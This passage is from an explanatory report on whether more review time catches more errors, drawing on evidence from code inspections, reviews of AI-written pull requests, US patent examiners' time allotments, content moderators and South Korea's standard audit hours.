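Adding reviewers is another way to put more hours into a review. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested this in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, using a Lucent Technologies project to build a compiler for telephone-exchange software. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, they randomly varied the number of teams inspecting each piece of code (one or two) and the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four). They drew reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

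Inspections with more reviewers took more hours of work but did not find significantly more defects. Using two teams instead of one made no significant difference either, nor did having the author repair the defects the first team found before the second team began. Only inspections by a single reviewer stood out as ineffective. The researchers dropped that arrangement after seven inspections because they had promised not to put the product at risk, so the poor results could have been due to chance.

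Porter and colleagues didn't vary how long each person spent, so their experiment doesn't directly test pace. It does suggest that adding hours doesn't reliably find more defects, at least when people are already working carefully. The organisation generally limited reviewers to 300 lines over at most two hours. The median inspection used 22 person-hours per thousand lines, counting everyone's preparation and meetings, compared with 2.5 for one person reading at 400 lines an hour.

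The result is surprising because reviewers often found completely different defects in the same code, which would normally be a good reason to add another reviewer. The lack of overlap also suggests that each reviewer found only a small share of the defects. If a piece of code contained ten defects and two reviewers each found two at random, they would have no defects in common 62% of the time.

Extra reviewers may have had a real benefit that was too small for the experiment to detect. The number of defects found varied widely between inspections, and only 13 inspections had four reviewers. Like Cohen, the researchers did not know how many defects each piece of code contained, so they compared defects found per line and relied on random assignment to even out differences in the code. Random assignment makes the comparison between team sizes fair on average, but a few unusually good or bad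 pieces of code can still distort it.

More reviewing also produced many comments unrelated to defects. Of the issues that teams recorded in meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% concerned readability or style, and 22% were false alarms that led to no change. Only 13% of the issues that individuals noted beforehand were true defects. Judging these inspections by the number of comments would therefore mean counting mostly style issues.

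A second paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), looked for what did explain the differences. The reviewers, the code's author and the code itself accounted for much more of the variation than the size or number of teams. Longer pieces of code tended to yield more defects, but the correlation was only 0.40. The researchers concluded that better techniques for finding defects would help more than rearranging the process.

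Paulk saw something similar in an industrial project with five programmers, where the share of defects that code reviews caught differed significantly between programmers. The project had only 15 modules, too few for firm conclusions. But both projects give managers reason to consider who should review a piece of code before deciding how many hours to allow for it.

### Reviewing code written by AI

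AI tools can now produce code faster than people can read it, so many teams have much more to review. Unlike a permission prompt, which covers a single action, a pull request usually presents a finished piece of work. Several studies from 2026 describe how people review AI-written pull requests, but none measures how many defects reviewers miss.

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from before and after the announcement. Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, and the total number of pull requests slightly more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half.

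| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Because people also skipped more of them, each person probably reviewed about 60% more than before. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

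A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so these figures don't prove that people stopped paying attention. The company didn't record how long anyone spent reading. It did record the time from the first human review until the change was merged or the request was closed. That time was about 20% longer for AI-written changes than for other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. But it includes time when the request was waiting for someone to return to it, so the increase doesn't show that people examined AI-written code more closely.

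He and colleagues looked for signs of damage after the changes went in. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence about missed defects. A defect might go unnoticed for months, or a colleague might fix it instead of the author. However, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer was submitting 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new ones that reviewers had missed. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they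 had no records linking each fix to the defect it repaired.

The usual advice to limit the size of pull requests would have made little difference at this company. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, still far below 200. People had too many changes to review, and a size limit could have increased that number if developers split their work into more pieces.

A low review rate for AI-written code may have little to do with AI. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review. But among projects that also had human-written pull requests in the data, 29% of the AI-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones received no review. The projects that review least seem to account for much of the 61%.

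In these shared projects, at least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. Excluding those instructions and other automated commands, people wrote about 1.4 comments per AI-written pull request they took part in reviewing, and 2.4 per human-written one.

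Fewer comments could mean that people read AI-written code less carefully, or that they had less to object to. The remaining comments also include remarks like "thanks" and "done", so 2.4 comments may involve little checking.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when an AI had written the code. He and colleagues found no such increase at their company. The extra rounds might mean that reviewers caught more defects, but they could also mean that the code needed more work or that the AI kept misunderstanding the comments.

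Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience about how they decide which AI-written pull requests to spend time on. Few would reject a change just because AI wrote it. They were more willing to review one if the contributor explained its purpose, had tested it and would take responsibility for it afterwards. This is sensible, but it means that review time depends partly on how trustworthy a change looks. AI tools are good at writing confident descriptions, so a change may look safer than it is.

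Developers often say they are reviewing code less thoroughly than they would like. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. Among other things, they asked how often a problem occurred and whether it had become more or less common since AI tools arrived.

| Problem | Happens at least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
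|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |

One developer said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Another said they used to read less closely when an author had a good record, but now had to examine every change as if an intern had written it. Most developers said AI had made their own reviews better and faster. Yet those who used AI to review code were no less likely to have trouble keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because the people with the most to review were the ones using it.

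These are opinions about thoroughness from the 9% of invited developers who responded, and developers can misjudge how well they review. They may overlook a serious defect even when they read every line, or concentrate on the few lines that matter when they feel rushed. The survey also can't count defects that respondents never noticed.

The interviews include one clear example of a defect missed in review. A developer described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their email. The team realised this only after merging the change.

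## What happens when an employer sets the time per case?

Most programmers choose how fast they review code, so a slow review may reflect difficult code or a careful reviewer. In some jobs, the employer decides how long a case should take. If the time allowed changes for reasons unrelated to the cases, researchers can see how the same reviewer's decisions change with it. The US patent office gives examiners less time per case whenever it promotes them, which provides unusually good evidence on this question.

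### What patent examiners do

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time. The application contains claims, which define what the patent would cover. An examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and decides whether the claims meet the legal requirements. The invention must be new, meaning no single earlier document describes it. It must also not be obvious to someone skilled in the field. To reject a claim as obvious, an examiner often has to use several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, so these rejections take the most time.

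Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017). That includes reading it, searching, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's lawyer. Applicants can amend rejected claims and try again, so the 19 hours may be spread over several years.

The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can give a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding the crucial document will therefore approve a claim that should have failed, which is a miss. Rejecting a valid claim is a false alarm. Examiners reject at least one claim as obvious in 72% of applications, so faulty claims are common and the low-prevalence effect probably isn't the main cause of misses.

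The hours allotted depend on the technology and on the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale, the General Schedule (GS). Each promotion cuts the allotted hours by roughly 10% to 15%.

| Pay grade | Hours for a simple tool | Hours for an AI invention |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

These figures determine how much work an examiner must finish, and the office checks progress every two weeks. They don't limit the time for any one application, so an examiner can save time on easy applications and spend it on hard ones.

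### Following examiners through promotions

In an earlier study, *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) compared different examiners and found that more experienced ones cited less prior art and granted more patents. But experienced examiners tend to have higher grades and less time per application, and those who stay for decades may differ from those who leave.

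In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) compared the same examiners at different grades. They matched staff records to more than a million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a specialist group, so a promotion shouldn't bring an examiner more deserving applications.

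The table shows the estimated changes, in percentage points, as an examiner rises from GS-7 to GS-14 and the time allowed for each application falls by about half. Both models adjust for the year of the decision, and the second also estimates a separate effect for each two-year band of experience.

| Measure | Average | Change, simpler model | Change, with experience bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
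| Obviousness as a share of the grounds for rejection | 45% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner supplied | 55% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44% | not reported | −7.0 |

Examiners with less time granted more applications, used the most laborious kind of rejection less often, and supplied less of the prior art. The prior-art figure is a crude measure of searching because it covers only applications that became patents.

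The size of the increase in grants is less certain than its direction. Adding the experience bands nearly halved the estimate. In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, her written answers to the US Senate, Wasserman reported that an analysis with five more years of data found an increase of about 19 points even after controlling for experience. She called the results nearly identical to the earlier ones, but the comparable earlier figure appears to be 10.3 points.

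The timing of the changes is stronger evidence that promotions matter. From GS-12 upwards, an examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if the examiner stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than five percentage points below its level on arrival. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, and that each cut in hours sets them back. If so, experience eventually makes examiners stricter, although comparing senior and junior examiners suggests the opposite.

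Higher pay is unlikely to explain the increase, because examiners' grant rates didn't keep climbing when they got raises within a grade, which don't reduce their time per case. Grant rates rose with promotion in all 37 technology groups the researchers examined. They also checked whether examiners received different kinds of application after promotion, such as more already filed in Europe or Japan, and found no meaningful change.

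### Did the extra patents deserve to be granted?

Checking the validity of a million patents is impractical, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied for patents in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application. When a US examiner was promoted from grade GS-7 to GS-14, the share of that examiner's patents that both foreign offices also allowed fell by seven percentage points.

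A rough calculation shows why a fall of that size matters. Suppose an examiner at GS-7 grants 60 of every 100 applications, and both foreign offices allow half of those inventions, or 30. At GS-14, the examiner grants 70, and both foreign offices allow 43% of them, also about 30. The ten extra patents would then all be for inventions that at least one foreign office did not allow. With more time at GS-7, the examiner would have rejected those ten and still granted the 30 that both offices allowed. The examiner would therefore have been better at separating sound applications from doubtful ones, not just readier to reject.

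The starting levels in this example are approximate, and the rise in grants is based on all applications, not only those also filed abroad. The seven-point fall could plausibly be anywhere from three to eleven points. If it were three points, about three of the ten extra patents would have passed both foreign offices.

Failing abroad also doesn't prove that a patent is invalid. In the example, half of the junior examiner's patents fail the same test, and an applicant may abandon a foreign application for commercial reasons. But this would distort the comparison only if it happened more often as the American examiner moved up the pay scale.

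An earlier version of this research, Frakes and Wasserman (2014), used different signs of quality. Owners were generally less likely to renew patents granted after these promotions, and later patents were less likely to cite them. Those measures reflect usefulness as well as validity, since a valid patent can cover something nobody wants.

Some critics do not accept that bad patents are a serious problem. In IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'*, the patent attorney Gene Quinn argues that it is irrational to expect perfection from a process that costs an applicant $10,000 to $20,000, when challengers often spend more than $1 million trying to invalidate a patent. The article also raises the question of whose standard makes a patent invalid, since different tribunals have applied different tests.

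These are mainly objections to paying for more examination, and they don't explain why the same examiner grants more patents when given less time. But Quinn also points out that examiners can't be expected to find the best prior art, which limits what extra hours can achieve. If the crucial document is an obscure catalogue that no examiner would think to look for, more search time won't improve the chance of finding it.

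### What else changes with a promotion?

Senior examiners get less supervision as well as less time. While at GS-13 they can gain the power to issue some decisions without a colleague's approval, and at GS-14 they can sign off on everything. Some might grant more patents because nobody is checking. But in the model with experience bands, 6.6 of the 10.3 points came before examiners gained any of this authority.

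Supervisors may also informally relax their checks at lower grades. Frakes and Wasserman think this is a less likely explanation, partly because obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds. That argument is weak, since obviousness rejections are the most laborious and an examiner who wanted to avoid work would have good reason to skip them. The timing is more persuasive, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and later fell. For weaker supervision to explain this, supervisors would have to stop checking at each promotion and then slowly start again.

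The effects of promotion and experience are hardest to separate at the lower grades. Only 16% of examiners at GS-7 stay there for more than a year, so the estimates for that grade depend heavily on examiners who were promoted slowly. In their comments to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman called separating the two effects "a very challenging statistical exercise" and encouraged the office to run controlled experiments with examination time.

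Wilson-deGrazia's thesis, *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (2019), offers a more favourable view of senior examiners. In one chapter, Wilson-deGrazia and two colleagues argue that examiners learn to negotiate. Instead of sending a formal rejection, they discuss narrower claims with the applicant and grant the amended application in the first round. When the researchers separated out these negotiated grants, the remaining first-round grants no longer rose with experience, and they rose with seniority only at GS-14. Negotiated claims narrowed about as much as claims that had gone through one formal rejection. Wilson-deGrazia did much of the thesis research while employed at the patent office, which gave access to internal data but may also have encouraged sympathy with its examiners.

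The chapter is good evidence that examiners can grant applications quickly without being careless. But it explains little of the rise in the overall grant rate, because examiners grant only about 9% of applications in the first round. In one of the chapter's preferred comparisons, first-round grants were 3.3 percentage points more common at GS-14 than at GS-9. Frakes and Wasserman found that the overall grant rate rose by 7.7 or 14.8 points between the same two grades, depending on the model. Narrower claims may also still be invalid, so the amount of narrowing measures quality only indirectly.

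### Rushing can also cause false alarms

Patent examiners who are short of time sometimes reject applications rather than approve them. In *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, Frakes and Wasserman (2024) studied the end of each two-week quota period. Before 2011, examiners completed many first reviews on the last day, and they were far less likely to grant those applications in the first round. The researchers think many of these were hasty rejections by examiners who had put off the work. An examiner can still do a proper review after a weak rejection, but a mistaken grant is final.

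This can be reconciled with the 2017 article, which argued that hurried examiners would have little reason to issue weak rejections. An examiner might reject an application to meet Friday's deadline, then run short of time in a later round and grant it. Counting only first-round decisions would miss the grant and make the examiner look strict.

In 2011, the patent office added bonuses for keeping down the average number of days per review. Last-day reviews fell by about half, and the signs of hasty rejections almost disappeared. Applications moved through the office faster, and examiners' decisions agreed with the European office's as often as before. The bonuses changed when examiners did their work but left the allotted hours the same, so some of the harm from time pressure came from poor scheduling.

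### Would more hours lead to fewer bad patents?

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as one at GS-7, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. Wasserman later estimated that doubling every examiner's time would reduce the number of patents by roughly 80,000 a year.

Both estimates assume that adding hours would help as much as removing them hurts. Senior examiners who got their old hours back might search more, or they might keep the habits they formed under pressure. Doubling the allotment would give a GS-7 examiner 39 hours for a simple tool, about twice as long as anyone in the table gets. The benefit of those extra hours is a guess, but the detection curve suggests they would help less than the first 20.

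In 2010, the patent office gave examiners two more hours for every application, an increase of about 12%. Wasserman used the change to test whether lawyers charged more to respond to rejections, and found that they did not. Comparing the quality of patents from before and after the change could test error detection more directly, although other changes at the office could make the result harder to interpret.

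Giving examiners more time might partly pay for itself. Wasserman estimates that doubling their time would save an average of 0.56 rounds of review per application, since they would spend fewer rounds on poor rejections. According to IPWatchdog, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save $904 million, mostly by avoiding litigation. The savings depend on the same assumption about how examiners would use the extra hours.

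### Content moderators

Content moderators decide whether posts on social media and similar services break the rules. When users or software flag a post, it joins a queue, and a moderator leaves it up, removes it or passes it to a specialist. An employer can set a target for average handling time, the mean number of seconds per decision. It can also measure accuracy by having a second person review a sample of the moderator's decisions.

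A target for average time per case, like a patent examiner's allotment, lets people spend longer on hard cases if they hurry through easy ones. With a target of 30 seconds, a moderator who watches a five-minute video uses the time for ten posts, so it is tempting to judge the video from its opening.

Time targets for moderators plausibly cause mistakes, but the patent results can't show how many. A patent examiner given two fewer hours has less time to search a huge body of documents. A moderator usually has the whole post on the screen and may recognise an obvious threat in two seconds. Extra time would probably matter more for a long video, an unfamiliar dialect or a joke that makes sense only in context.

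Moderators can report that they felt rushed and describe particular mistakes, but their accounts don't show how much the error rate would change if they had ten more seconds per case. A company's count of posts restored after an appeal can reveal wrongful removals that someone contested, but it leaves out harmful posts that a moderator wrongly left up.

Accuracy scores can be misleading too. Suppose 5% of posts in a queue break the rules, and two moderators judge each post independently. The table compares a careful pair with a hasty pair who remove only the most blatant violations.

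| | Careful pair | Hasty pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts that each moderator catches | 80% | 40% |
| Acceptable posts that each moderator removes | 5% | 1% |
| Each moderator's decisions that are correct | 94% | 96% |
| Decisions on which the two agree | 89% | 96% |

The hasty moderators catch half as many rule-breaking posts but score higher on both accuracy and agreement. Most posts are acceptable, so leaving nearly everything up is usually correct, and a second moderator who does the same will usually agree. A company that shortened its handling-time target and tracked only these scores could conclude that quality had improved.

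To score moderators more reliably, the company could have several experienced people judge each sampled post without a time limit, and report detection and false alarms separately. Those judges might still disagree about whether a post is satire or abuse, or the rules might change before the next sample. Adding posts whose status nobody disputes to the queue would avoid such disagreements, but it would measure performance mainly on easy cases. To isolate the effect of time, the company would also have to randomly assign different time limits to moderators working from the same queue.

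### Allotted time and time used

A change in allotted time doesn't necessarily change how long people work on a case. Frakes and Wasserman knew how many hours the patent office allotted, but not how many each examiner spent. A newly promoted examiner might work unpaid evenings to keep searching as before. Another might never have used the full allotment, in which case a small cut would make little difference.

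The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *OIG Analysis of Patent Examiners' Time and Attendance* (2016) compared the hours that about 8,400 examiners claimed over 15 months with records of building entry, network connections and computer use. It found no evidence of work for 288,479 hours, about 2% of the total. In a reply quoted in IPWatchdog's *Commerce IG Report* (2016), the patent office emphasised that the percentage was small and shrinking.

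The investigators gave examiners the benefit of the doubt. They could treat someone who entered the building at 9 a.m. as working until 10 p.m., and they counted remote examiners as working for as long as their computers stayed connected. When some remote examiners switched to equipment that recorded their activity more reliably, their unsupported time rose by an average of 16 minutes a day. Using computer activity to decide when office-based examiners stopped work could have added another 327,000 unsupported hours, bringing the total to about 4%.

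Even 4% of a 19-hour review is less than 50 minutes, while a single promotion removes two or three hours, so most examiners probably have too little unused time to cancel out the cut. But about 5% of examiners accounted for 43% of the missing hours.

Three-quarters of that group had above-average performance ratings, which was not unusual, since about 80% of all examiners with any unsupported time in a nine-month analysis had such ratings. The Inspector General suggested that production targets were out of date because they did not reflect current efficiencies, whereas Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that examiners need more time. Both could be right about different examiners, since one can finish early by searching efficiently and another by searching too little. A record of hours and completed cases doesn't distinguish between them.

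Unsupported hours also peaked in the months after quarterly production deadlines. Some examiners may have worked intensely to meet the deadline and then eased off. Their average hours per application could look adequate even if they had rushed the applications they finished last.

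## Do more audit hours find more misstatements?

Auditors check whether a company's published accounts contain misstatements, which are figures that are wrong by mistake or because someone falsified them. A large company records too many transactions to check them all, so auditors test a sample. They might pick 100 invoices and compare each one with the contract and the bank records. With extra hours, an auditor can test more items, examine each one more closely, or both, whereas a patent examiner can only search longer on the applications that arrive.

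### More items or a closer look?

Suppose an auditor picks n items at random. If p is the prevalence of errors and s is the detection rate per item, each item has a chance p × s of containing an error that the auditor notices. The chance of finding at least one error in the whole sample is

1 − (1 − p × s)^n

If 1% of items contain an error, an auditor who never overlooks anything has a 63% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100. The other 37% of the time, the sample contains no errors. An auditor who has a 50% chance of catching each error has a 39% chance of finding at least one, and will report a clean sample 61% of the time.

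Finding the first error matters a lot in an audit because it usually gives the auditor a reason to test more. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, a checker who catches every error would need to check 299 items, and one who catches half would need to check 598. Doubling the sample therefore almost exactly offsets halving the detection rate.

That might suggest glancing at as many items as possible, since the first seconds of examination are the most productive. But each item also takes time to set up. The auditor has to open the file, find the matching contract and work out what the payment was for. Suppose this takes 30 seconds per item, after which detection follows the curve from the earlier example, with T at 60 seconds and a ceiling of 90%. If 1% of items are faulty, an hour of work produces these results:

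| Total time per item | Items tested in an hour | Detection rate per item | Errors found in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 90 | 14% | 0.12 |
| 82 seconds | 44 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 210 seconds | 17 | 86% | 0.15 |

At 40 seconds per item, the auditor spends most of the hour opening files. At 210 seconds, the auditor keeps looking at each item long after finding most of the errors they are likely to find. The best total is about 82 seconds per item, even though the auditor then misses nearly half of the errors in the items tested.

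If S is the start-up time, the best examination time t satisfies

exp(t/T) = 1 + (t + S)/T

Neither prevalence nor the ceiling appears in this equation, so an auditor who expects fewer errors should not change the time per item for that reason. The best time per item does depend on start-up time. If start-up took five minutes per item, the auditor should examine each one for about two minutes instead of 52 seconds. If it took no time, the shortest possible glance would be best.

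The answer can be different when every item must be checked before it takes effect, as with prescriptions or changes to a program. No item would otherwise go unexamined, so the reviewer can't use time saved on one to test another that would have been skipped, and every faulty item the reviewer misses takes effect. Suppose 1,000 items arrive and ten are faulty. At 82 seconds each, the reviewer needs 23 hours and misses about five faulty items. At 210 seconds each, the reviewer needs 58 hours and misses one or two. The slower pace adds nearly 11 hours of work for each additional error caught, which is too much for a typing mistake but could be worthwhile for a fatal overdose.

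Real audits differ from this model in several ways. Auditors choose large transactions and accounts that are likely to be wrong, which raises the error rate in their sample. Sampling more recorded transactions also wouldn't reveal some misstatements. A debt that the company left out of its books has no entry to select, and an optimistic estimate of a factory's value may be a single figure that calls for judgement.

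### South Korea's standard audit hours

Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, write that only South Korea and Greece disclose how long audits take. After an accounting fraud at the shipbuilder Daewoo came to light in 2015, South Korea's parliament passed a law under which the accountants' professional body sets standard hours for each audit. The rule first applied to accounts for 2019.

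The Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants divides companies into 11 groups, mainly by size and whether their shares trade on a stock exchange. It originally exempted companies with assets below 20 billion won (very roughly $15 million). Within each group, a company's size and industry determine a basic number of audit hours. The institute then adjusts that number for features of the company that make an audit harder or easier, such as how many subsidiaries it has, how much of its business is in high-risk accounts, whether it is losing money and whether its auditor is new. The final figure also depends on the audit team and the company's circumstances.

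To soften the change, the institute limited how fast the standard could rise. For most companies, the standard could initially be at most 30% above the previous year's actual hours. If an audit had taken 1,000 hours and the formula gave 1,600, the first year's standard was capped at 1,300. The largest companies, with assets of at least 2 trillion won, had a 50% limit and had to meet the full standard immediately. Smaller companies had to meet only part of it.

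The rule works partly like a minimum review time, although it covers a whole audit and the team decides how to divide the hours among thousands of items. If an auditor falls far short of the standard, the client may lose the right to choose its own auditor. In *Hangonghoe Announces Revision of Standard Audit Hours*, Park describes the standard as the minimum hours that auditors must put in. The Korean Accounting Association, an academic body, has argued that it should be only a guideline, and companies complain that auditors treat a rough estimate as compulsory.

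Average audit hours rose 38%, from 1,553 in 2017 to 2,149 in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. Fees rose 84%.

### Smaller accruals in the first year

Nobody has a list of the misstatements that Korean auditors missed, so researchers usually look for indirect signs of them. The most common sign is discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its business brought in. All honest accounting produces them, for instance when a company records a sale before the customer pays. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's normal accruals from its assets and changes in its sales. The difference between actual and predicted accruals is called discretionary because managers may have created it by skewing their estimates to make the accounts look better.

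Kim and Jeong compared the accounts of listed Korean companies for 2018, the last year without the rule, with those for 2019. They measured the size of discretionary accruals, regardless of whether they raised or lowered profit. After adjusting for company size, debt, losses and other factors, they found that discretionary accruals had fallen by 1.1% of a company's assets, about a seventh of the two-year average of 7.7%.

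The study had no comparison group, because the rule applied to listed companies generally. Much else changed between 2018 and 2019, and any of it could have contributed. In the same package of reforms, the government toughened penalties for accounting fraud and required large companies to have their internal financial controls audited. The different starting requirements for large and small companies could have provided a rough comparison, but Kim and Jeong did not use them that way.

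Of the 1,936 companies with usable figures for both years, 952 had smaller discretionary accruals in 2019 and 984 had larger ones. The average still fell because the decreases were, on average, bigger than the increases. If the rule had made auditing better at companies generally, one would expect more than half of them to have smaller discretionary accruals.

Kim and Jeong then tested whether companies improved more when their audit hours rose more, and found that an extra 10% of hours went with a further reduction in accruals of 0.45% of assets. But they ran this test only on the 952 companies that had improved, which can produce a link even if longer audits make no difference. Suppose audit hours rise by 10% at a group of stable companies, and accruals rise by two points at half of them and fall by two points at the rest. At a second group, which is going through upheaval, hours rise by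 40%, and accruals rise by six points at half the companies and fall by six points at the rest. Neither group improves on average. But if a researcher drops every company whose accruals grew, the remaining companies show a two-point improvement where hours rose by 10% and a six-point improvement where hours rose by 40%.

Including the other 984 companies would show whether something like this happened. Without them, the second test is weak evidence that the extra hours caused the improvement.

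### Why accruals are a poor substitute for missed errors

Discretionary accruals are mostly noise from an auditor's point of view. In Kim and Jeong's data, their median size was 4.4% of assets. For a company with assets of 100 billion won and a yearly profit of 5 billion, that would be 4.4 billion won, almost as much as its profit. If its managers had secretly inflated profit by 10%, that would add only half a billion. The statistical model can't reliably distinguish such a fraud from an unusual but honest year.

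Accruals can also shrink without auditors catching more misstatements. Managers who expect a longer audit may manipulate less, which is a benefit but not better detection. Auditors may also refuse unusual but legitimate accounting treatments. Korean companies raised this objection when they saw the falling figures, arguing that auditors had insisted on the most conventional options. In signal detection terms, the auditors may only have lowered their criterion, without getting better at telling misstatements from legitimate treatments.

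Evidence from elsewhere has some of the same problems. Kim and Jeong cite a study of Greek companies from 1994 to 2002 in which shorter audits were associated with accruals that raised profits and with more companies hitting their earnings targets. That pattern suggests manipulation more strongly than large accruals in either direction do. They also cite American research on audits for the Texas education authorities in the 1980s, which found that longer audits did better in quality-control reviews. Reviewing the audit itself is closer to a direct test, but reviewers may also reward thorough paperwork, which takes time whether or not it helps find errors.

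### What the regulator's study found

The Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, asked the Korean Accounting Association to evaluate the reforms. Asia Economy reported the results in April 2023. Discretionary accruals were smaller in 2019 and 2020 than before, and longer audits were associated with smaller accruals. But the association did not conclude that the rule had caused the change, and the results did not establish a clear improvement in audit quality.

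It also examined audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors persuade a company to make before it publishes its accounts. It measured these by the share of companies whose profit changed by more than 5% during the audit. An adjustment is a much better sign of a caught error than a small accrual, because the auditor objected to a particular figure and the company changed it. But the number of adjustments depends on how many errors the company made as well as how many the auditor caught.

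Because of that ambiguity, the association interpreted the same measure in opposite ways. It counted more adjustments as a success for the standard hours, because auditors with more time should catch more errors. It also counted fewer adjustments as a success for stricter internal controls, because companies with good controls should make fewer errors. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the two reforms began at about the same time, so almost any change in the total could count as a success for one of them. Companies also said that the study couldn't be used to distinguish corrections of real errors from changes demanded by overcautious auditors.

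One finding seems to count against the rule. According to Asia Economy's *Interpreted as contributing to quality improvement due to increased audit time*, longer audits were more likely to lead to adjustments both before and after 2019, but the link weakened after the rule took effect. The association took this as a sign that extra hours were becoming less useful, which would fit the flattening of the detection curve.

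The link between hours and adjustments may have weakened even if an hour of auditing was still worth as much as before. When auditors choose their own hours, suspicious books and arguments over corrections both lengthen audits, so longer audits tend to have more adjustments even if the extra time finds nothing. Once a formula sets many of the hours, auditors have less freedom to vary them, and this part of the link should fade. The earlier link might therefore have exaggerated the value of an hour.

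### More restatements after the reform

A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published, so it often shows that an earlier audit missed something. Yoon and Chung (2025), in *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements*, scored restatements by severity from 0 to 3 in 12,970 annual accounts from 2016 to 2022. After accounting for differences between companies, audits were about 37% longer after the reform. The average restatement score rose by 0.065, which is large compared with the average of 0.105 over the whole period.

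Yoon and Chung attribute 44% of the rise to longer hours. Their method assumes that longer hours lead to restatements, but correcting old accounts also adds hours. The same calculation attributes 91% of the rise to higher fees, which don't uncover errors by themselves. Both estimates may include the effects of other changes that came with the reform.

One of those changes was that, from 2020, listed companies that had picked their own auditor for six years had to accept one chosen by the regulator for the next three. In Yoon and Chung's analysis, the first year with any new auditor was associated with a rise of 0.070 in the restatement score, slightly more than the change associated with the reform as a whole. A new auditor may spot errors that the previous one let through year after year, but may also interpret the accounting rules differently.

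Even so, research has found that forced changes of auditor came with much higher fees and no confirmed gain in quality. In November 2026, 이데일리's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* reported that the regulator would reconsider these changes from scratch starting in 2027.

If longer audits catch more errors, restatements should rise at first, as auditors uncover old mistakes, and then fall as fewer new ones get through. Yoon and Chung mention American research in which greater audit effort was associated with fewer restatements, which would be the second stage. They treated 2019 to 2022 as a single period, so their results can't show whether Korean restatements had begun to fall.

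### Criticism of the formula

Earlier experience in South Korea suggests that a standard can shorten audits as well as lengthen them. From 2011 to 2014, the accountants' institute published average hours by industry and company size, with no penalty for ignoring them. In research described by Kim and Jeong, auditors below the average increased their hours, while those above it cut theirs every year. More hours were associated with smaller accruals in audits below the average, but there was no significant association in audits above it.

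To prevent such cuts, the compulsory version never set a company's standard below its actual audit hours from the previous year. But an unusually long audit can then raise the standard for the next one, even if the cause was temporary.

The formula may also fit the work poorly. 최, 조 and colleagues (2026), in *표준감사시간 산출모형의 적정성 검토*, calculated the standard hours for individual companies and compared them with the hours auditors reported. Audits of listed companies generally took longer than the standard, while audits of unlisted companies fell short. Some adjustments for company features had no statistical support. The rule probably isn't why audits of listed companies are long, since they generally exceed the standard, and the shortfalls at unlisted companies suggest that it doesn't reliably work as a minimum.

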